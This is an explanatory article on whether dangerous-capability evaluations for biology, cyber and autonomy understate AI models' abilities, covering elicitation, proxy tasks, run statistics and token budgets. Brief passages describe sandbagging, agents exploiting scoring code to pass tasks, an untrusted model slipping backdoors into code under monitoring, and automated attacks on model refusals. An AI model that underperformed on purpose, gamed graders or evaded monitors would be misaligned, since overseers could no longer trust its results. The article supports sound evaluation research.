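# Are dangerous-capability evaluations for biology, cyber and autonomy conservative estimates of what AI models can do?

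## What do these evaluations measure, and what does “conservative” mean?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do tasks that could contribute to severe harm. Most of these tests cover biology (whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon), cyber (whether it could break into computer systems) or autonomy (whether it could work for long stretches without a person directing it). AI developers run them before they release a model, and some government institutes run their own.

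Companies use the results when making release decisions. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over a hundred experts. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Many contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards, such as restrictions on who may use the model. A company can then cite a score below the threshold as a reason to release the model without those safeguards.

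That argument fails if the score understates what the model could do when other people use it. Developers have already faced this problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had not shown that the models could give such help, but showing that they could not is much harder.

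### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model with a search engine, a code editor and a day of computing can do much more for an attacker than the same model answering from memory in one line.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In the test described in *PropensityBench* (2025), researchers provide an agent (a model that acts through software tools) with an objective, a safe tool, and simulated tools that would give it a dangerous power in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or self-proliferation. The safe tool returns error messages, and the researchers watch whether the agent switches to a dangerous one. Because the researchers supply the dangerous power, the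 test cannot show whether the model could have produced it unaided. In a capability test, evaluators ask the model to do something dangerous, or a stand-in for it, and record whether it succeeds.

The boundary between capability and propensity is not perfectly sharp. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, acknowledges this and offers a working definition because its author knows of no precise one. For example, sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is a propensity, but the evaluator sees only a low capability score.

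Safeguards are separate from capability. Developers train released models to refuse certain requests, and they add filters that block some questions and answers. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal separately from knowledge in twelve commercial models, using chemical and biological questions. Each model took a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. An automated attacker then tried to get past its refusals over many turns, and a second model graded how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted the attacker, and those that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they did comply. The correlations between the three measures ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56. These figures are rough because they come from only twelve models, but they are low enough that a refusal rate is a poor guide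 to what a model knows. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a similar result for biological design, where refusals poorly predicted the risk of protein sequences written by language models.

Jin and colleagues count all three measures as parts of "dangerous capability", but the dispute over low scores is mostly about the narrower question of what the model can do when nothing stops it. An evaluator who tests the public version of a model may get many refusals and learn little about what it can do, so developers often test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse.

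Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. It depends on many things outside the model, including who wants to do the harm, what equipment and materials they have, and how well defenders do their work. A model could write flawless instructions for a weapon and still add little risk if nobody able to follow them wanted to. Uplift is an intermediate concept between capability and risk, and it means how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

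### The main kinds of test

The easiest biology test to run is a written exam. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's risk assessment of one of its models, uses a typical set. It includes WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, the Virology Capabilities Test, which is private, and other private tests that are closer to work on harmful agents. On WMDP, the model picks one of four answers to each question, and the evaluators count the correct ones. Repeating this for every new model takes almost no effort, but it measures only whether the model can recognize the right answer.

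*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents with access to tools. It recommends tasks that each match a single step on a path to harm, so that the scores can be combined to estimate success on the whole path. Such an estimate should account for retries. A model that completes each of five independent steps 80% of the time will complete all five in a single pass about 33% of the time, but a person who can notice a failed step and repeat it will do far better.

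Uplift studies measure how much access to a model helps people perform a task. Researchers might ask novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure, giving half of them a chatbot and the internet and the other half only the internet, and then compare the results. These trials come closest to measuring what matters for misuse, but they are slow and expensive, and developers may have moved on to a newer model by the time a trial ends.

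The basic cyber evaluation is the capture-the-flag puzzle, a format borrowed from the training of human security specialists. The evaluators plant a flaw in a program or a server, hide a string of characters (the flag) behind it, and give the agent a command line. If the agent returns the right string, it has found a way in. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, in which the agent might start with an ordinary employee's account and have to reach a protected database. It must survey the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, and an early mistake can end the attempt. Ranges therefore test whether the agent can combine skills that the puzzles test separately.

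For autonomy, evaluators collect software and research tasks, time skilled people on each one, and measure how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. If a model completes nine in ten of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take four hours, and almost none that take a week, its 50% time horizon is four hours. This is the person's working time, and the model may finish in a few minutes. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon for the same model, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its rate. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

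### Elicitation

These scores all depend on how hard the evaluators tried at elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. The simplest method is prompting, which means rewording the instructions or adding worked examples. Evaluators can also build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory and repeated turns. They can raise the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt. Models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, so a small budget can stop them before they finish. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples or rewards until it does the task better. Fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that changes the model itself.

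*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) includes an example from a cyber benchmark. In the original run, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 5% score had greatly understated what the model could do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score a determined user could reach with the same model.

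Human intuition is a weak guide to how large the gap is, partly because a model's best strategy may not resemble a person's. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training a model to copy how humans work might make it perform worse.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

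Redwood Research breaks the reasoning into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of the harm, builds a proxy task (a safe or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one), elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the harm. In Redwood's example, the measure of harm is the number of backdoors, or hidden entrances, that an untrustworthy model would slip into a company's code. Researchers give the model programming problems under monitoring, prompt it to attempt promising attacks, and estimate statistically how many backdoors it might insert in real use. For biology, the measure might be the chance that a novice with a chatbot produces a dangerous virus, and the proxy might be a written virology test.

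Mistakes in listing harms mostly lead evaluations to understate danger, because nobody tests for a threat that nobody listed. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that identifies a biological threat human experts have missed. No evaluator would have written a question about that threat. A developer can also overstate danger by counting every competent answer about pathogens as a step towards a weapon, but then a test exists and others can dispute what its results mean.

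Proxy tasks can overstate or understate what a model can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that researchers cannot ethically ask people to make a pathogen, so they need substitutes, which can be easier than the real task. A model may reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut, or may have seen similar questions in its training data. Even a high score earned without either advantage may not carry over to laboratory work. A substitute can also be too narrow and miss dangerous abilities. Meta's report acknowledges that its tests concentrate on knowledge and experimental design and do not cover every ability that could help in practice.

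Researchers can measure how well a proxy tracks its target, but they often do not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that a proxy should predict results on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above, for example, 0.25 before anyone extends its findings to less similar tasks. Meeting that threshold would be progress, but an R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is weak evidence for a claim about weapons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, which found that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning that their builders used material that was easy to get. The review covered benchmarks of every kind, so it gives no separate rate for dangerous-capability tests.

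Elicitation errors mostly understate what a model can do. Weak prompts, a small token budget, leftover refusals and sandbagging all lower the score. The main exception is cheating, which raises the score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that found the answers directly, exploited the scoring code or used some other shortcut to satisfy the grader, and so got credit for tasks they had not done. Evaluators can detect this only by reading the full record of the run. In a cyber test, an agent that cheats by breaking into the scoring system has still shown some hacking skill.

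How much elicitation is enough depends on whether the threat is a human attacker or the model itself. For human attackers, Redwood Research compares the evaluators' labour and skill with the attackers'. For example, a red team (testers who play the attacker) of a hundred full-time contractors probably outmatches the lone terrorists it represents. That comparison does not help if the concern is that the model might deliberately perform worse in the test than in use. Evaluators then need some way to show that their methods would overcome this underperformance.

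The last step is to extrapolate from the proxy to the real world, and from the day of the test to the months after release. The score understates the danger if attackers try harder than the evaluators did or use scaffolds that did not exist at the time. It can overstate the danger if there are obstacles in the real world that the test leaves out, because one persistent weakness can make an agent useless in practice even while its overall score keeps rising. Developers can allow for some of this error by keeping a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold.

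The literature disagrees about what the four steps can show. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that aims for an upper bound, a number that the model will not exceed on the measure of harm in a particular deployment. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations establish only lower bounds, because a success proves that the model can do at least that much, while a failure may just mean that nobody found the right method. Still, both positions make an upper bound depend on conditions that a score alone cannot establish. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were reliably better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, and Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation a "messy empirical question".

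### Two meanings of “conservative”

Oxford Learner's Dictionaries define a conservative estimate as one "lower than what is probably the real amount or number". In risk assessment, a conservative estimate is one that errs towards assuming more danger, so an estimate of a harmful quantity is conservative when it is high. The UK nuclear industry's guide, the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), gives the example of a worker caught in an accident, for whom the best estimate of the radiation dose is 15 millisieverts and the conservative estimate is 60. The guide calls a choice of data or assumptions an optimism if it puts the result on the unsafe side of the best estimate.

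The two senses conflict in AI. A researcher who has spent an afternoon prompting a model may call the resulting score a conservative estimate of its ability, which is correct in ordinary English because the true figure is probably higher. A safety engineer would call the same score optimistic. Writers on AI risk tend to use the word as engineers do. Jin and colleagues say that their test "conservatively bounds" the help available to a non-expert, because their attacker works from expert-written material that most novices would lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that requires conservatism because other people may put far more effort into elicitation than the company did. Asking whether dangerous-capability evaluations are conservative therefore means asking whether they err towards overstating the danger.

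The argument for conservative estimates is older than AI. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a report on how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risk, compares the choice to planning a ride to the airport. A traveller who would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late allows for a long queue, even if her best guess is a short one. One committee member wrote the appendix, and the full committee did not endorse its position. But its mathematical argument applies even to a decision-maker who minds both kinds of error equally. Suppose a risk has a median estimate of X and a standard error of a factor of ten in either direction, which is more precision than most people would claim for the risk from a new AI model. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is X multiplied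 by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. That comes to roughly 14X. The long upper tail pulls the mean far above the median, so even this decision-maker needs a figure of about 14X.

Overstating risk also causes problems. Cautious assumptions multiply, so setting each of three inputs to a dose calculation at ten times its best estimate can inflate the result a thousandfold. The nuclear guide warns that a safety case built this way loses credibility and can even do harm, for instance by sending maintenance workers into radioactive areas for inspections that the real hazard does not justify. An AI evaluation that flagged every model as dangerous would have a similar defect, since developers could not use it to tell which models needed stronger safeguards.

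### Ability on the task and danger in the world

Whether an evaluation is conservative thus depends on two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the score understates the model's ability on the task, which depends mainly on elicitation. The second is whether the task overstates or understates the real danger, which depends on the proxy and the extrapolation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* uses the standard terms for these, internal and external validity. The two questions need separate answers, because better prompts don't make a written exam a test of laboratory work, and even a perfectly realistic cyber range gives a misleading score if the agent runs out of tokens halfway through.

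The two errors can also offset each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces a sound laboratory plan in 20% of attempts when the evaluators run it and in 60% when a determined user does. If one in six sound plans would work in practice, the user succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluators' 20% overstates the danger despite their poor elicitation. If half would work, the user succeeds 30% of the time, and the 20% understates the danger.

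Relying on such an offset without measuring both parts would be rash. A new scaffold can increase what people get out of a released model within days, while laboratory work stays about as hard as it was, so an offset that held at release can later fail without any change to the model. For a similar problem, the nuclear guide calls for the analysis as a whole to be conservative, though not every element of it, and for authors to state which assumptions are optimistic and which are conservative. By that standard, a developer could defend a score from modest elicitation if it acknowledged the weakness and gave evidence that something else in the argument more than made up for it.

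## What does a failed test prove?

A failed test shows only that the model did not succeed with those prompts and tools in the attempts it had, whereas a success shows that it can do the task, barring a shortcut or a grading error. Barnett and Thiergart therefore accept test results as lower bounds on capability but not as upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. On a long task, the agent may have failed only because it ran out of tokens, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute.

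Barnett and Thiergart also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that can do all but one part of a dangerous task might learn the missing part if an attacker pastes in the right manual or a few worked examples. Evaluators cannot easily predict whether that would work.

A failure can still be good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the test would probably have revealed it. Suppose evaluators start with even odds that a model can do some task. If their setup would bring out the ability nine times in ten, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the setup would bring it out three times in ten, the probability falls only to about 41%. But evaluators rarely know how likely their setup is to bring out an ability.

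Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. When a trial finds no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In an AI evaluation, thoroughness corresponds to elicitation, and the number of patients corresponds to the number of runs, which is the only one of the two that statistics can help with.

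### No successes in n runs

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would produce n straight failures less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

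When n is above about 30, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The exact expression also works at other confidence levels, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives as a reason to prefer it. For 99% confidence, an evaluator replaces 0.05 with 0.01, and the limit rises to about 4.6/n.

If a model fails all 50 runs of a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 5.8%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 50 runs about 60% of the time (0.99^50), so the test would usually miss the ability. Yet a user with 100 independent tries on that model would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

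Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. For a single task, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*). After n failures, putting the 95% upper limit on p into this formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) on a user's chance of success in k tries. If the user gets as many tries as the evaluators made, the evaluators can rule out only a chance above 95%. To show that the user's chance is below 1%, they need about 300 failed runs for every try the user might make. For 100 tries, that means roughly 30,000 failed runs, which would be very expensive if each run takes an agent several hours.

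### When many tries help an attacker

The 63% figure depends on three assumptions: the tries are independent, the user can recognise a success, and the user's task resembles the one in the test.

The formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chance of success when attempts aren't independent. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt is independent and has the same probability of success, which excludes methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as repairing a program after reading its error messages. A real attacker can use those methods and may do better than the formula predicts. But attempts can also share a cause of failure. Suppose a model's 1% average comes from one kind of server that it always breaks into and 99 kinds that it never does. A hundred attempts against one randomly chosen kind then have a 1% chance of producing a success, not the 63% that the formula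 predicts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a less extreme version, in which the success rate varies smoothly between problems, and the chance of no success falls much more slowly with extra attempts than it would at a single fixed rate. An attacker who can move to a new random target after each failure still has a 63% chance. Evaluators who run 50 attempts against one kind of server learn almost nothing about the others.

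How much an attacker gains from many tries also depends on how easily they can tell which try worked. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems, and the share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% to 56%. Each problem came with automatic tests, so a user could have kept the solution that passed. On mathematics problems without such a check, a small model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. But a user would still have to pick one answer to each problem. When the researchers picked by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

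Repeated tries help more with hacking than with laboratory work because an attacker can usually tell within seconds whether code has broken into a server. Someone with a hundred candidate laboratory protocols may need days and scarce materials to test each one, and if an experiment fails, they may not know whether the protocol was wrong or they made a mistake. If 1% of the protocols would work and the person can test only five, the chance of success is about 5%. A good way to check protocols on paper would raise that figure, so an evaluator should also ask whether the model can judge its own output.

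Repeated attempts do not always reveal an ability. Brown and colleagues tested the Pythia models, an older family with less training on code, on a set of competitive programming problems. The models solved none of them, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

The similarity assumption is the hardest to defend. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but attackers do not draw their tasks from that set. The 5.8% limit likewise applies only to the task and setup that were tested. More runs lower the limit but do not make it more relevant to a different task.

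### Why more tasks cannot replace more runs

Evaluators usually run many tasks a few times each. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n runs per task do not, in general, determine the success rate over more than n tries, however many similar tasks evaluators add.

This is because two tasks can look the same in a few attempts and differ greatly over many. A task that the model solves once in 500 attempts produces no successes in 16 attempts 97% of the time, so it looks almost the same as an impossible one. Yet the model would have an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If p is the model's chance of solving a task in one attempt, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k across tasks, which depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. The pooled results of n attempts per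 task can be used to estimate these averages only up to p^n. Testing more tasks makes those estimates more precise but doesn't provide the averages of higher powers.

Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' published records, which contain 10,000 attempts at each problem, to measure how much uncertainty remains after 16 attempts per problem, assuming an unlimited supply of similar problems. Their programming example is the closest to a dangerous-capability test, because the model failed most of the problems. It solved about 16% of them within 16 tries. That result was compatible with solving anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7% within 1,000 tries, and the full records put the figure at about 29%. Across the four cases, the highest compatible failure rate ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for the programming example narrowed almost to a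 single value, but a real test with only 140 problems would leave much more uncertainty than one with unlimited problems.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. Kazdan and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one, and used more of the attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts matched the results of 10,000 real attempts better than earlier methods did. Singh and Singh fitted the same kind of curve to four cases. It predicted too many failures in three of them, an error that understates a dangerous ability, and too few in the fourth.

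### Estimating small success rates from partial progress

Evaluators can also study rare successes by measuring how far the model gets. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposed two methods for long agent tasks. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) explained the mathematics behind both and tested them against the success rates of complete runs.

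The milestone method divides a task into ordered steps. The evaluators start the agent at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones, record how often it passes, and multiply the rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1)

If an agent passes each of four steps 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who ran only the complete task would probably never see a success, but a few dozen runs of each step would reveal the 10% rates.

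The multiplication is valid only if every solution passes through the chosen steps in the chosen order. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks involving a command line, Python code and logic or mathematics questions, using GPT-4o for most and GPT-3.5 Turbo for the easier ones. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, it fell outside for seven, and the method consistently underestimated the agents because they had found routes that the milestones left out. The researchers chose tasks with a strict sequence, which favours the method, so they expect a larger bias in messier work such as debugging a big program.

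For tasks that the model cannot complete even when started from milestones, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method counts the expert's help as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

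This formula is biased low because it halves the estimate at each step even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion. An agent whose first suggestion is right at all ten steps of a task gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, although it might complete the task almost every time on its own. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little correlation with the agents' real success rates and were consistently too low. They judged the method unreliable for safety decisions. The milestone method is more useful, but it also tends to underestimate, so a low estimate from either method is not an upper bound on what an agent can do.

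### From one complete run to many attempts

A milestone estimate also describes only one complete run, and an attacker may keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study what a record of failures at every milestone implies about a long series of attempts. They find that the answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

Suppose a task has four steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of passing a step each time it tries. It can make 100 attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing the task is about one in a million. If it keeps the steps it has completed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about 1.8%. An intruder who has stolen a working password can often still use it after a later mistake, but may have to start again if the defenders detect the intrusion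 and lock them out.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to one of Phuong and colleagues' results. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of success in one complete run below 1 in 2,700. The new analysis calculates how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

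Even these figures rest on the assumptions that the agent has no alternative route and that it never does better in use than it did from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. The second assumption can fail when success at different steps has a shared cause. Suppose an agent has the right approach in 10% of its attempts at a two-step task, and that it then passes both steps but otherwise fails both. Separate tests of the steps would each show a 10% success rate, and multiplying them would give 1%, but the agent would complete the task 10% of the time.

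Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better estimators from the statistics of rare events, and researchers have since done so for rare model outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling in which researchers alter a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses multilevel splitting, which repeatedly keeps the samples closest to the rare event and generates new ones from them. It also introduces a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits a safety test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the test queries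 most likely to produce a bad answer, and report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. These methods estimate how often a model gives a certain kind of response. Their success at this does not show that they would work for an agent that must complete a long task, where evaluators may not know all the routes to success.

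## How much does a larger computing budget change the result?

A model that fails a task with 2 million tokens might solve it with 20 million. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator can give each run a large token budget and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The evaluator can then use the same runs to calculate the success rate at any budget up to that limit, whereas a published score gives the rate at only one.

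If a model's score has levelled off as the token budget grows, more tokens would probably add little in that setup. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the same model could do with the same tools.

### Cyber tests with 50 million tokens

Evaluators used to have a good reason to set small budgets, because older agents lost track of what they had tried, recovered badly from mistakes and so wasted most of the extra tokens. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models on security tasks, published evidence that this had changed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests of models released before and during November 2025 on part of each organisation's private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed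 the agent's earlier work during each attempt, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

All the models had higher success rates with larger budgets, and newer models improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

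Each doubling of the budget raised the success rates AISI measured by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, an increase that could take it across a capability threshold. This is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

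The study had too few runs to measure the success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. AISI concluded that earlier time-horizon estimates made with smaller budgets were probably "too conservative", meaning too low.

### Results across seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They ran five benchmarks on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They also reused AISI's records of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on a cyber range called "The Last Ones". In all, the study covered twelve different models.

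The setup for the five main benchmarks differed from the usual one in three ways. Each run had a larger token budget, between 5 million and 30 million. The model summarised its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers, although a second model ended the run if three answers in a row were effectively the same. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it learned only that its answer had been saved.

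The table shows the average gain from raising the budget, with both kinds of run combined. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the largest one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
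| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in mid-2026, uses a starting budget of 1 million tokens instead and reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks at 10 million tokens.

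On the capture-the-flag tasks, the ones closest to a dangerous-capability test, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, even this large budget was too small to show the most these models could do.

Newer models gained more from large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. They did not always need fewer tokens. An evaluation with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next. Progress is also uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection.

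The result also depends on how evaluators divide the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting one long run's budget among ten shorter runs raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the same split added less than three percentage points, because each run needed many tokens before it made progress.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared long runs by four agents with starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. It used fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space, where each attempt gets a numerical score. If the same agent makes one set of n independent attempts and another of m, the first set contains the best result with probability n/(n + m), so a set with ten times as many attempts wins by odds of ten to one. Several agents at first improved faster than independent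 attempts would, because they learned from their own earlier work. All four kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but by then they were gaining less than they would have from fresh starts. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions produced a better result than using one long session or ten short ones. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on a single run can therefore understate what the model can do with it.

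### Telling the agent when it is right

Telling an agent that its answer is wrong gives it a reason to keep looking. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether it was right, and 9.3 points without this feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to the agent's eventual success.

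The researchers scored even the runs without feedback generously, giving credit if any submitted answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Rates fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept correct answers once they had found them.

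The gain from running a model several times can depend on having an answer key. In one experiment, *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Combining the three runs by consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points, and taking a majority vote raised it by 0.5. Using the answer key to choose the best run raised it by 4.5 points.

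Telling a model whether each attempt worked makes a cyber test only slightly more generous than real use, since hackers can usually tell at once. AISI's cyber tests told agents only whether they had completed the task, with no hints about partial progress. In biology, real feedback comes much more slowly, so marking each answer right or wrong can overstate the help a novice would get, which errs on the side of caution. Running a test with and without this feedback would show how much it affects the score.

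### Why fixed caps cut off the longest tasks first

Long tasks need more tokens. AISI examined 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

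tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α

Here c is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and an agent needs 50,000 tokens for each minute of human work. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then covers tasks of up to 50 minutes, and a cap of 50 million covers tasks of up to about 17 hours. Under the lower cap, an agent that could do all of these tasks would fail every one longer than 50 minutes, and an evaluator could easily mistake that for a limit on its skill. In AISI's tests, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours.

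For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimated trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at that budget, compared with 67 to 91 days at the lower one. A developer who sets a safety margin from low-budget results could therefore underestimate what the current model can do and how quickly later models will reach the threshold.

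Lyptus Research found a similar effect on its own cyber tasks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the longest task in the collection took 12 hours and that only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. The May analysis also reports that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI had kept the cap to compare models over time, and acknowledged that doing so understated what they could do.

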